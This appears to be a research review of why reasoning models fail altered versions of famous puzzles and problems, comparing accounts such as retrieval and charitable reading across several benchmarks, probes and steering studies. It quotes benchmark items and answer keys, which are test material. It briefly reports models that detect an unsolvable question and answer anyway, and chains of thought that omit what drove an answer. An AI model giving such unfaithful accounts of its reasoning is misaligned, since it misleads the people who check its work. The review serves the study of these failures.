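Simplifying a puzzle often leaves room for several answers. In one puzzle from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, the solver must find a particular scroll in a long line with as few inspections as possible, and the scroll's position is already known. The answer key gives one inspection, but zero is also defensible, because you don't need to inspect a scroll to find it if you know where it is.

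In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this kind of ambiguity. They wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles and revised the wording whenever a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended questions to limit the possible answers.

In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen. The heat makes that implausible, but "How did the dog do it?" still leaves many possible answers. In the rewritten question, the model has to choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This version is easier to mark, but it gives the model an alternative to the familiar answer, which a real user wouldn't do.

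The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved only 89 of the 149 altered puzzles, even after the revisions for unintended answers. Some ambiguity may remain, but it is unlikely to explain all 60 failures.

Results also depend on how answers are marked. Strict marking accepts only the intended answer, so it can penalise a sensible alternative, while permissive marking accepts any answer that works, which can reward the habit the test is meant to detect. For the altered cowboy riddle, the permissive key of Fascendini and colleagues accepts the answer that the horse is named Sunday and the cowboy left on Monday. That answer is logically possible, but a model would also write it if it had recalled the original riddle and adjusted the ending.

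The choice between permissive and strict marking made only a modest difference to the overall result. After adjustment for differences between riddles, the odds of a right answer were about 11 times as high on the originals as on the altered riddles under permissive marking, and about 14 times as high under strict marking. Researchers could avoid this choice by recording separately whether an answer is defensible and whether it repeats the original solution.

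### What the account predicts

If models ignore a change because they think it is a mistake, telling them that the wording is intentional should remove most of the errors. The "no typos" statement helped Qwen3-32B, but even with the best wording the model got more than half of the altered mathematics problems wrong. With the least effective wording, its accuracy on the altered MATH-500 problems rose by only about one point. Some of the remaining errors probably come from hard or faulty problems, so not all of them are evidence against this view.

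Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a related instruction on five fairly small open models, telling them not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, from 50% to 56% for the best model and from 27% to 37% for the one that gained most. This is a weaker test, because the models weren't told that the puzzle was correct as written. Still, the instruction should have given them less reason to guess what the writer really wanted.

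The account also predicts that chains of thought will mention the suspected slip. Some do, including the one about the Tower of Hanoi, so the account fits at least some failures well. For it to explain most failures, such mentions would have to be common in failed attempts. Even then, a model that has already started on the familiar solution may write "this is probably a typo" to justify continuing, as the unchecked-commitment account would predict. A missing mention isn't conclusive either, since a chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer.

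The numbers in a solution can show which question the model was answering. If o1 had taken 15 purple chameleons as a slip for 13, it should have calculated with 13 and answered "no". It calculated with 15, so it was answering the question as written, and a charitable reading can't explain why it used the old method.

Gemini's answer of 10 open lockers fits the charitable-reading and retrieval accounts equally well, because 10 is correct for the original puzzle. Disguising the locker puzzle wouldn't show which account is right, because in an unfamiliar setting the model would have no famous solution to recall and no reason to assume the famous question was meant.

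## Whether models can solve the altered problem once it is disguised

A model that fails an altered problem may lack the ability to solve it, in which case memory isn't the cause. The failure may instead come from interference, meaning the model could solve the problem if it didn't resemble a famous one. All four accounts depend on some kind of interference, so this is the first dispute to settle.

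The disguise test involves retelling the altered problem in a new setting with the same logic. A disguised version of the altered chameleon puzzle has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The problem is to determine whether everyone can end up supporting the same team. They can, because if each Spurs fan meets a different Arsenal fan, they all switch to Chelsea. If a model solves this version but fails the one about chameleons, it has the necessary ability, and the resemblance to the famous puzzle probably caused the failure.

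A model that fails both versions is harder to interpret. It may lack the ability, or it may have recognised the old puzzle despite the disguise. Some models will also solve the altered problem and fail the disguised one, because the retelling is clumsy or because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. The net effect over many problems is

share of failures removed = (disguised score − altered score) ÷ (100 − altered score)

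If a model solves 40% of the altered problems and 70% of the disguised ones, disguising the problems halves its failure rate, from 60% to 30%.

### Easy versions of 97 famous puzzles

In the main test of this kind, Malek and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 97 well-known puzzles and wrote a trivial variant of each, in a dataset they call Unpuzzles. Four people marked the models' answers and noted which solutions contained steps or assumptions from the original puzzle.

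| Model | Originals solved | Altered puzzles solved | Solutions to altered puzzles with material from the original (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not counted |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 |
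| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 63 |

Every model did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. The gap ranges from 13 points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The paper's text gives these gaps as 9.1 and 54 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

One riddle asks how many ducks there are if two are ahead of a duck, two are behind a duck and one is in the middle. The answer is three ducks in a row. The altered version has two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so there are five ducks. o1 answered three and explained that "the chicken" was the nickname of one of the ducks.

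Most of the wrong solutions to the altered puzzles contained material from the originals. This was true of 32 of o1's 39 wrong solutions. Across the eight models with counts, the share ranged from 73% to 91%. Malek and colleagues left o3 and DeepSeek R1 out of the count because these models often gave only a final answer.

Interference may explain fewer of the errors than these high counts suggest, because borrowed material doesn't always cause an error. Six of o1's solutions and 13 of GPT-4o's contained it and still reached the right answer. A model might also fall back on what it remembers because it can't solve the problem. The disguised versions are a better test of cause because they make the problem look less like the remembered one without changing its logic.

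### The effect of the disguise

Malek and colleagues disguised 64 of the altered puzzles, choosing those with a number or a category as the answer. They had o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrite each puzzle, then checked the results and edited some.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Disguised | Gain from disguise (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% | 19 | 28% |
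| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% | 17 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% | 12 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% | 11 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% | 9 | 15% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% | 9 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% | 8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6 | 18% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% | 5 | 20% |

All nine models did better on the disguised versions, so resemblance to the original causes some failures. For most models, though, disguising the puzzles removed only about a fifth of the failures. Even with the disguise, o1 missed 41% of puzzles that are meant to be obvious.

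Each of the 64 problems is worth about 1.6 points, so o3's gain amounts to three problems and could be chance. All nine models gained, which is harder to dismiss as chance, but they answered the same problems, so a few unusually clear rewrites would have raised every score.

The way the researchers chose the problems probably exaggerates the gain. They wanted altered puzzles that large models failed, but they kept a disguised version only if the model that wrote it could solve it. This second filter can't explain the whole gain, because GPT-4o wrote none of the rewrites and gained the most.

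Other features of the test could hide part of the effect. The football version still has three groups whose members meet in pairs and switch to the third group, so a model may well match it to the chameleon puzzle. A disguise can also make a problem resemble a different famous puzzle. In one altered puzzle, a man in the dark has socks in three colours and wants one for each foot, so he needs only two. o1 answered four, the solution to another common puzzle about guaranteeing a matching pair.

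The marking may be a larger problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only six of the 97 originals wrong when people marked them, but the second table implies about 18 wrong among 64 of the same puzzles. The two tables must come from different runs or different marking, and the second probably relied on automatic checks of the final answer. At least one printed answer is also wrong. For a puzzle with 53 socks, 38 of them blue or red, it gives 38 as the number that must be drawn to guarantee a black pair. Those 38 could all be blue or red, so the right answer is 40. Some of the failures that remain after disguise may be correct answers marked wrong, so o1's 41% is not a reliable measure of inability.

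The two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash also provide evidence about the training account. They did equally well on the original puzzles, but the thinking version scored 17 points lower than the other on the altered puzzles and 22 points lower on the disguised ones. If training for long reasoning had mainly made the model more likely to follow famous solutions, disguising the puzzles should have narrowed that gap. The thinking version may instead overcomplicate easy problems in general. The evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models on 64 problems.

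### Putting the original in front of the model

Researchers can also make the altered problem's resemblance to the original more obvious by showing the model the original problem with its solution. If resemblance causes the failure, one might expect this to make the failure worse.

Huang and colleagues tried this with MATH-Perturb. On the simple changes, which keep the original method valid, the worked example helped most models, and GPT-4o's score rose from 62.0% to 77.1%. On the hard changes, which break the method, the effects mostly cancelled out:

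| Model | Score without the original | Score with the original | Problems it fixed | Problems it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 78.5% | 78.5% | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 49.5% | 57 | 27 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the example supplied useful mathematics but also misled the models. Some of the 24 problems that went from right to wrong probably did so because of ordinary variation between runs. o1-mini solved one of the altered problems in 75% of 20 attempts, so a second run without any example would also have turned some right answers into wrong ones. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how many of the 24 changes the example caused.

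The original version of that problem asks for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the altered version asks for the smallest integer that satisfies a similar one. o1-mini solved the new equation correctly, finding 10 and 13, but gave both as its answer, as the original question would require.

Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard changes matched the answer to the original problem, although Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of the errors they read to memorisation. A remembered method that no longer applies usually gives a new wrong number, so counting repeated answers would miss most errors caused by memorisation.

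Developers often train models on the training portion of MATH, so if models had memorised particular problems, the drop should be larger for those problems than for ones from the test portion. GPT-4o did lose more on the training problems (31 points, against 23 on the test problems), but o1-mini lost slightly less (15 points, against 17). The comparison is weak because the test problems are also easy to find online.

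Showing the original helped more on simpler problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* introduced RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of written problems in Chinese and 57 pairs about pictures. Each altered problem changes one condition so that the solution is completely different. In one original, two cars drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h, and the problem is to find when they meet. In the altered problem, they drive away from each other and never meet.

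o1's score fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. RoR-Bench has no disguised versions, so it can't formally rule out inability, but most of the problems are at primary-school level.

Most of the drop would remain even without the 32 written problems that have no solution. Models rarely reply that a question can't be answered, and o1 got 14% of these problems right and DeepSeek R1 got 3%. But leaving them out would raise the overall scores only to about 34% for o1 and 28% for DeepSeek R1.

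When the prompt included the original problem and its solution, o1's score on the altered problems rose to 38.2% and DeepSeek R1's to 28.4%. If a model already remembers the original solution, seeing it again may not make the model much more likely to follow it, while seeing the two nearly identical problems together makes the difference easier to spot.

Results on the picture problems, many of them based on famous optical illusions, resemble those on the riddle pairs. GPT-4o and o1 were among the best models on the originals, with 87% and 90%, but scored only 15% and 19% on the altered versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 63% on the originals and 38% on the altered versions. The OpenAI models were much more likely to name the illusion before answering, which fits the retrieval account. But the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that naming the illusion caused the errors.

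### When familiar wording isn't the problem

Some failures persist when a problem's setting changes. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

Changing only the two numbers in the problem leaves its premise and difficulty the same. Across four versions that differed only in these numbers, with 60 attempts at each, GPT-4's accuracy ranged from almost 0 to almost 100%. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better overall, but their accuracy still varied a lot.

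Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models had the necessary skills by asking how many girls there were in total in the same family, which is also M + 1. Models answered this reliably, so they could read the question and do the addition. When the researchers replaced the siblings with friends, accuracy again swung widely. A model can therefore have every skill a problem needs and still fail it in more than one setting, even when no premise has changed.

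These swings suggest that the disguise test might have given a different result with different numbers. Malek and colleagues used one disguised version of each puzzle, often with new numbers. Using several disguised versions of each puzzle would make the comparison more reliable.

Unfamiliar wording can also make a problem harder. When it does, the accuracy gained by disguising the problem understates how much the remembered solution was interfering. In *HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), 21 reasoning models attempted more than 5,000 variants of ten logic games. Average accuracy fell from about 64% on existing versions of the games to about 35% on the variants. Much of the drop came from added difficulty, since bigger grids and more empty cells caused the largest losses. But the open models' accuracy on Sudoku also fell by 23 points when the puzzle had an unusual form, such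 as letters in place of digits or irregularly shaped boxes. According to Liang and colleagues, such changes hurt performance even when they don't make a puzzle harder.

Disguising the altered problem may help a model by making it less likely to recall the old solution, but may also hurt it by removing a familiar format. The scores show only the net effect.

### New rules for arithmetic

Arithmetic is a demanding test of interference, because models are trained on it far more than on any single puzzle. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) applies nine made-up rules to ordinary sums from GSM8K. One rule reverses the digits of every number before the calculation, then reverses the digits of the result. Under this rule, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, so the answer is 223. If a model answers 133, it has used ordinary arithmetic, and O'Brien and colleagues call this a reversion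 error.

GPT-5 scored 19.8% when it had neither the rule nor any examples. It had no way of knowing the rule, so the low score isn't evidence of a bad habit. The ordinary answer is also right under the new rule in about 20% of the problems. GPT-5 scored 83.7% when the prompt stated the rule, and 96.4% when the prompt also included 512 worked examples.

A strong model can mostly set aside even its most practised method when told that the problem has changed. Altered puzzles come without this warning, which may be one reason models have so much trouble with them.

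Reversion errors were more persistent when models had to work out the rule from examples. Qwen2.5-72B made fewer of them on most rules as it saw more examples, but even with 512 examples it still made many on the rule about reversed digits. These errors are only partial evidence of interference, because ordinary arithmetic is also a sensible fallback for a model that hasn't worked out the new rule.

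A comparison of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gives some support to the training account. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general model scored 34.7% and the version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, which is about the score that using ordinary arithmetic would give. The extra training may have strengthened the usual rules or made the model worse at learning from a long prompt. Neither model is a reasoning model, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of training for long reasoning.

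### Why retrieval and charitable reading look the same

The disguise test supports the retrieval account's prediction that familiar wording causes some of the failures. The result also fits the unchecked-commitment account, because a model that never recalls the wrong method doesn't have to abandon it. But the charitable-reading account also predicts a higher score on the disguised problem, because the disguise removes the grounds for suspecting a mistake in the problem's wording. A higher score therefore can't distinguish the charitable-reading account from the retrieval account.

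In Phantom Recall, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed the constraints or numbers of famous puzzles. Models were almost perfect on the originals, but on the altered versions Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Individual answers sometimes show whether a model recalled the original solution or read the new wording charitably. In one altered puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so no two can meet head-on. One model wrote that it was interpreting this as "randomly pick a direction", then gave the original answer of 3/4. It was open about its charitable reading, which was reasonable given the odd phrase. Two other replies gave the same answer without mentioning the wording, so they could reflect either recall or a charitable reading.

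In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose the safest of three rooms. One room usually holds lions that haven't eaten for years and must be dead, but the altered version changes this to three days. One model's answer repeated the three days correctly but still chose the lions, on the grounds that they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone. The answer didn't correct "days" to "years", so a charitable reading of the change as a typo is a poor explanation for it. The model seems to have recalled the old conclusion and adjusted the facts to fit.

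To separate the accounts across many problems, researchers need to keep the familiar wording and remove the reason to suspect a mistake. RoR-Bench comes close by repeating its test with a statement that the problems were correct and an instruction to follow their literal meaning. o1's score on the altered problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, closing about a fifth of the gap to its score on the originals. DeepSeek R1's rose only from 22.7% to 26.3%. Part of each gain may come from closer reading rather than less suspicion of a typo, and a model might still suspect one despite the statement. Even so, it is hard to argue that most of these failures were attempts to answer the question the user meant.

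## Whether the change is noticed and outweighed or never registered

A model that follows the familiar solution may have missed the change, or it may have registered the change but given more weight to the familiar parts of the problem. Fixing the first failure means improving how the model reads the problem, while fixing the second means getting it to give the change more weight when it chooses a method. The charitable-reading account, in which the model dismisses the change as a typo, can explain only cases where the model registered the change.

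A model can also register a change without working out what follows from it. For example, o1 used the new number of purple chameleons in its calculation but may not have worked out that every purple chameleon could now meet a yellow one.

### Why the written reasoning can't settle it

Models can mention a fact without using it, so checking whether a model mentions the change is not enough. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up study of the car-wash question, counted how many answers stated the deciding fact, that the car has to be at the car wash. In one set of 20 answers, two stated this and recommended driving, five stated it without recommending driving, and four recommended driving without stating it. The counts came from a search for set phrases, so they may be off by a few.

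Asking the model directly about the changed fact doesn't establish whether it noticed the change while solving the problem. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compares models' answers to factual questions about a situation with the action they choose in it, and notes that even when a model gets both wrong, the misreading may not have caused the wrong action. On an altered puzzle, a question such as "How many purple chameleons are there?" would also draw the model's attention to a number it may have overlooked.

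Models also hold information that they don't write down. A model represents each token it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a particular fact from them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe could tell faulty from sound reasoning with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection from the written text alone scored about 0.20 lower, and the gap appeared in nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

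Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that researchers should judge reasoning by its written steps as well as the final answer, but should also test whether those steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Doubts that models express and then ignore

Sometimes the written reasoning does show a model noticing a flaw in a question and carrying on. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 grade-school problems, which made them unsolvable. One asks how many metres James runs in a week of sprints without giving all the numbers needed. The right response is to say that something is missing.

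GPT-4o read each paragraph of the chains of thought and judged whether the model suspected that the problem had no solution.

| Model | Chains that expressed suspicion | Average paragraph where it first appeared | Answers that pointed out the gap and declined to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 16.5% |
| S1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek R1's answers | 83.3% | 3.9 | 24.6% |

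These models nearly always suspected the gap early, then usually gave an answer anyway. Their wording suggests that they don't doubt every question this way. DeepSeek R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response on the incomplete problems and about 4 times on complete ones. Its responses to the incomplete problems were longer, but these words were still about four times as common per token.

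Non-reasoning models declined to answer more often than these three, with GPT-4o doing so 46.9% of the time. But o1 had the highest rate, at 55.7%, so long reasoning doesn't always make a model less likely to decline. Training may pass on the tendency to answer anyway, since a small Qwen model declined less often after Fan and colleagues trained it on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's responses to unsolvable formulas.

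*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can detect unanswerable questions but often fail to say so. This is good evidence that a model can detect that something is wrong with a problem and not act on it, but it applies only partly to altered puzzles, which do have an answer. A model may answer a problem it has detected is unsolvable because its training rewarded answers and gave it little reason to decline. On an altered puzzle, it could take the change into account and still give an answer.

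Altered puzzles show signs of the same pattern. For example, Qwen3-32B failed on ReasoningTrap after promising starts, and the answer to the lions puzzle repeated that the lions had gone three days without food but still chose their room.

### The car-wash question

The car-wash question allows a more precise measurement. It spread in February 2026 after a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking. In a later test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

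Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly models preferred walking, using log-odds:

log-odds of walking = ln(P(walk) ÷ P(drive))

A score of 0 means both answers are equally likely, a positive score favours walking, and a negative score favours driving. Each increase of 2.3 points multiplies the odds of walking by ten, so +2.3 means 10 to 1 for walking and +4.6 means 100 to 1. The scale is useful here because a consideration that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor always moves the score by the same amount.

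The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. They added "Final:" after the prompt and measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word, without letting the model reason first. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense nearby and driving makes sense far away. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be below zero at every distance. If it only weighed that need against the distance, the score would follow the coffee-shop curve at a lower level:

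score for the car wash ≈ score for the coffee shop − weight of needing the car

The second pattern fits all seven models. The two curves had similar shapes, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve averaged 2.0 to 10.1 points lower. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Coffee shop 10 m away | Car wash 10 m away | Average shift over all distances | Shortest distance at which it would drive to the car wash |
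|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

For a coffee shop 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B's score of +8.4 means odds of about 4,400 to 1 for walking. For a car wash at the same distance, the score is +4.9, or about 134 to 1. The 3.5-point drop cut the odds by a factor of 33, but the model still gave driving a probability of less than 1%. The score would have had to drop by more than 8.4 points for the model to prefer driving.

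GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred driving at 100 metres. Its preference for walking was weak to begin with, about 2.5 to 1 even for coffee, so a small shift was enough to reverse it. It didn't give more weight to the car, since its score at 10 metres shifted by 3.0 points, slightly less than Qwen3-32B's. A test that counted only right answers would have suggested that only this model understood the question.

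### What the shift can and can't show

The shift doesn't prove that the models registered why the car has to be there. The car-wash questions mention a car and the coffee-shop questions don't, and the word alone could make "drive" more likely. In another test, the researchers blanked out the distance or replaced it with a vaguer or much longer one, and every model moved towards driving. Doing the same to the goal of washing the car had smaller effects, which went in both directions. If the models had been inferring from the goal that the car had to be there, removing the goal should have moved them towards walking. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that distance dominates the decision than that the models understood the constraint but gave distance more weight.

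The scores also measure the models' inclination before any reasoning. A long chain of thought could change that inclination, although Jo tested one of these models, Qwen3-8B, and found a strong preference for walking even after full chains of thought.

A second experiment used written answers and a better control. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit removes the constraint. In one pair, the edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. They measured

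selectivity = how often a model obeys the constraint when it applies − how often it acts as if it applied when it doesn't

Selectivity is how often a model chooses the option a constraint requires when the constraint applies, minus how often it chooses that option when the constraint doesn't apply. A model that always chooses that option gets every constrained question right but has a selectivity of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 100% of cases where the constraint applied and 18% of cases where it didn't, for a selectivity of 82 points. GPT-5.4's figures were 92% and 31%, for 61 points. Human raters scored about 87 points, but the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions, which inflates the raters' score. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so some of their right answers probably came from general caution.

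Models still missed constraints like the one in the car-wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. They obeyed these 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of constraint.

Stating the constraint helped the models that missed it most often. Llama 4 Scout missed constraints in 20% of its answers, and a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised its score by 16 points compared with an irrelevant clause of similar length. GPT-OSS-120B missed them in 13% of its answers and gained 12 points. Most of these misses went away once the constraint was in the text, which suggests that the models had failed to infer it. But a clause can also make a known constraint more prominent, so the gain doesn't rule out that the models had noticed the constraint and given it too little weight.

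This matters for altered puzzles, where the deciding change is already in the text. The car-wash question has an unstated constraint instead of an edited premise, so it shows only how a consideration could affect a decision without settling it. We would need a separate test to learn whether the same thing happens when someone changes the cowboy's day of departure.

### Signals inside the model

Looking at activations seems a natural way to find out what a model has registered. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) argues that models represent hidden constraints internally but don't connect them to the decision. It uses a probe to look for the constraint, then checks whether the strength of the signal predicts the model's preference. It also copies activations from a prompt that states the constraint into one that doesn't, to see whether the answer improves. Copying activations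 is an intervention, so it can show cause and effect, whereas a probe finds only a correlation.

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes almost perfectly detected errors that researchers had inserted into the context of five models, with scores above 0.98. But the signal didn't predict whether an error would reach the final answer. In one test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe could recover the correct value in about 74% of the cases where the model gave the wrong one.

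False premises produce a similar gap. The model in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) challenged none of the false premises when questioned in the normal way. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. When only questions selected by a probe of its activations included that instruction, it challenged roughly 40% of the false premises and 15% of the sound ones. The activations therefore contained information about the premises that the instruction alone did not bring out.

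### A direction for reasoning and recall

A more ambitious idea is that models have an internal setting for reasoning or remembering. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in four families of ordinary language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o sort questions by how much reasoning each needed, then averaged the models' activations for each group and took the difference:

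direction = average activation on reasoning questions − average activation on recall questions

A question's position along this direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's rating (0.84 in Llama 3 8B). This is only a correlation, but the researchers also added a multiple of the direction to the activations in one layer as the model answered. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a harder set of reasoning questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, while Mistral 7B gained at most about one point on each of the three reasoning tests.

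Pushing the models the other way hurt their performance more on *GSM-Symbolic*, which changes the names and numbers, than on the original GSM8K questions, as one would expect if they partly remembered the originals. But the old method still works on the changed questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction helps a model drop a method that no longer applies.

The direction may also separate the wrong things for this purpose. It distinguishes questions such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" from calculations such as (5 + 2) × 3, but a model that applies a remembered method to an altered puzzle is also calculating. o1's remainder argument would probably count as reasoning on this measure, even though the puzzle didn't need it.

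In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) re-examined the idea in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, using 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual ones. A single direction again separated the two groups, with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%, so much of the separation could come from differences in vocabulary.

Nabi then compared the model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. A single direction still separated the groups, but its average similarity to the old direction was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Researchers therefore can't assume that a direction found in an ordinary model means the same thing in a reasoning model trained from it. Nabi did not intervene on the activations, so the study can't show whether either direction affects the answers.

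### Steering between the prompt and memory

The choice between a changed premise and a familiar solution resembles a conflict between the prompt and what a model remembers. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied such conflicts in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In one example, the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The right answer is Antarctica, but the prompt includes a sentence placing the ridge in the Americas.

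The researchers calculated a direction from the difference between prompts with irrelevant sentences and prompts with relevant but false ones, then added it at chosen layers and words. When they added it at the false answer in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B went from almost never giving the remembered answer to giving it in up to 66% of cases on one set of questions. Subtracting it made the model copy from sentences it would normally ignore, in up to 34% of cases.

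This is causal evidence that a targeted change can shift a model between following the prompt and relying on its memory. "Easier to induce" in the title means that copying took a change about a tenth as strong, worked from more positions in the prompt and did less damage to the model's fluency. It doesn't mean a higher success rate, and the two tests used different kinds of sentences, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

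The result may not apply to altered puzzles, where a small push might not be enough to make a model follow the new premise. A model can copy "Americas" in one step, but it has to work out a new solution to use the fact that there are 15 purple chameleons. The prompts also told the models to copy an answer from the context if they found one, which may have affected the balance that the researchers measured.

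### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured what happens inside a large reasoning model as it solves matched original, altered and disguised versions of the same problem. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) is the closest in scale. It examined QwQ-32B on planning puzzles that disguise familiar block-stacking tasks with unrelated words but leave their premises unchanged. The model refined its internal representations of the objects and actions as it reasoned, and inserting the refined representations early on improved its performance.

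All three versions are necessary. Researchers could train a probe on unfamiliar problems, then use it to look for a signal of the deciding fact, such as the equal numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, inside the model. If the signal were clear in the football story but absent in the chameleon story, familiar wording would be keeping the model from registering the change. If it were equally clear in both, the model would more likely be registering the change and failing to use it. Researchers would then have to strengthen the signal and see whether the model switched methods, because a signal that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer.

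Such a study could use the 64 puzzle sets that Malek and colleagues already have in all three versions. Models could help write more, since 75% of the machine-written disguises in that work needed little or no editing. Access to activations is the harder requirement. Outside researchers can't get it for closed models such as o1, but they can for open-weight reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

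## Whether newer models, more thinking or better prompts remove the failure

If better models, longer thinking or clearer prompts removed this failure, that would be evidence about its cause. On the retrieval account, a model that remembers more of the famous problems should do worse on altered versions. On the unchecked-commitment account, better checking should cure the failure, so longer thinking should help by giving the model more chances to check. On the training account, longer thinking can make the failure worse. If the cause is charitable reading, clear wording should be enough to prevent the failure.

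Results from newer models are hard to interpret because these models usually both remember more and check better. A higher score on altered problems would show only that the better checking outweighed the stronger memory.

### Medical cases with one changed finding

The largest test of this kind, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses typical sets of symptoms in place of famous puzzles. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden chest pain, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a relative who has had a collapsed lung. In the first version, the patient has also had a collapsed lung, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the second, the patient has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung. The descriptions are otherwise identical, and a model without special help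 diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

The pairs came from a public dataset of 226,814 cases. Chen and colleagues kept the cases in which the dataset assigned almost the same probability to the right diagnosis and its closest rival. They then used a language model to find the detail that best separated the two diseases and replace it with evidence for the rival. They kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged that the changed case pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them valid.

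The main measure is the trap rate:

trap rate = pairs where the model solves the first case and repeats that diagnosis on the changed case ÷ pairs where it solves the first case

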